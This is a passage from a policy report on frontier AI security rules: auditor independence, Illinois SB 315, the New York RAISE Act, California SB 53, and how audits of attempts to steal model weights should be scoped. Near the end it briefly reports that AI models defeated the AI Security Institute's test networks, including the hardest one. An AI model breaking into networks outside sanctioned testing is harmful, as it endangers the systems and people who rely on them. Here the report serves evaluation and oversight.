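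An auditor hired in December will start work before the minimum standards come out, and could spend the first month agreeing a scope that later proves too narrow. The companies also choose and pay their own auditors. This is normal in financial auditing, but financial auditors work to detailed common rules and can face penalties for bad work.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

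| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| White House Accord | Signed; auditors due by 31 December | Outside auditors chosen by the companies |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
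| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of these companies. The incident reports may matter more than the fines, because they could eventually give researchers some of the data they need to compare failures with security scores, which nobody has done yet.

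How much the audits reveal will depend on their scope. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer that set itself easy targets will pass. They could also miss a route like Cathedral's, through business software, if they look only at the systems holding the weights. A more useful audit would specify the attacker, as RAND does, then let testers with that attacker's resources try to get in and report how far they got and when anyone noticed.

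Yearly audits may also be too slow. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported the first model to defeat its small, weakly defended network, and by 1 December two models had defeated its hardest network. A developer that passed an attack test in April would have had good reason to repeat it before the next yearly test was due.
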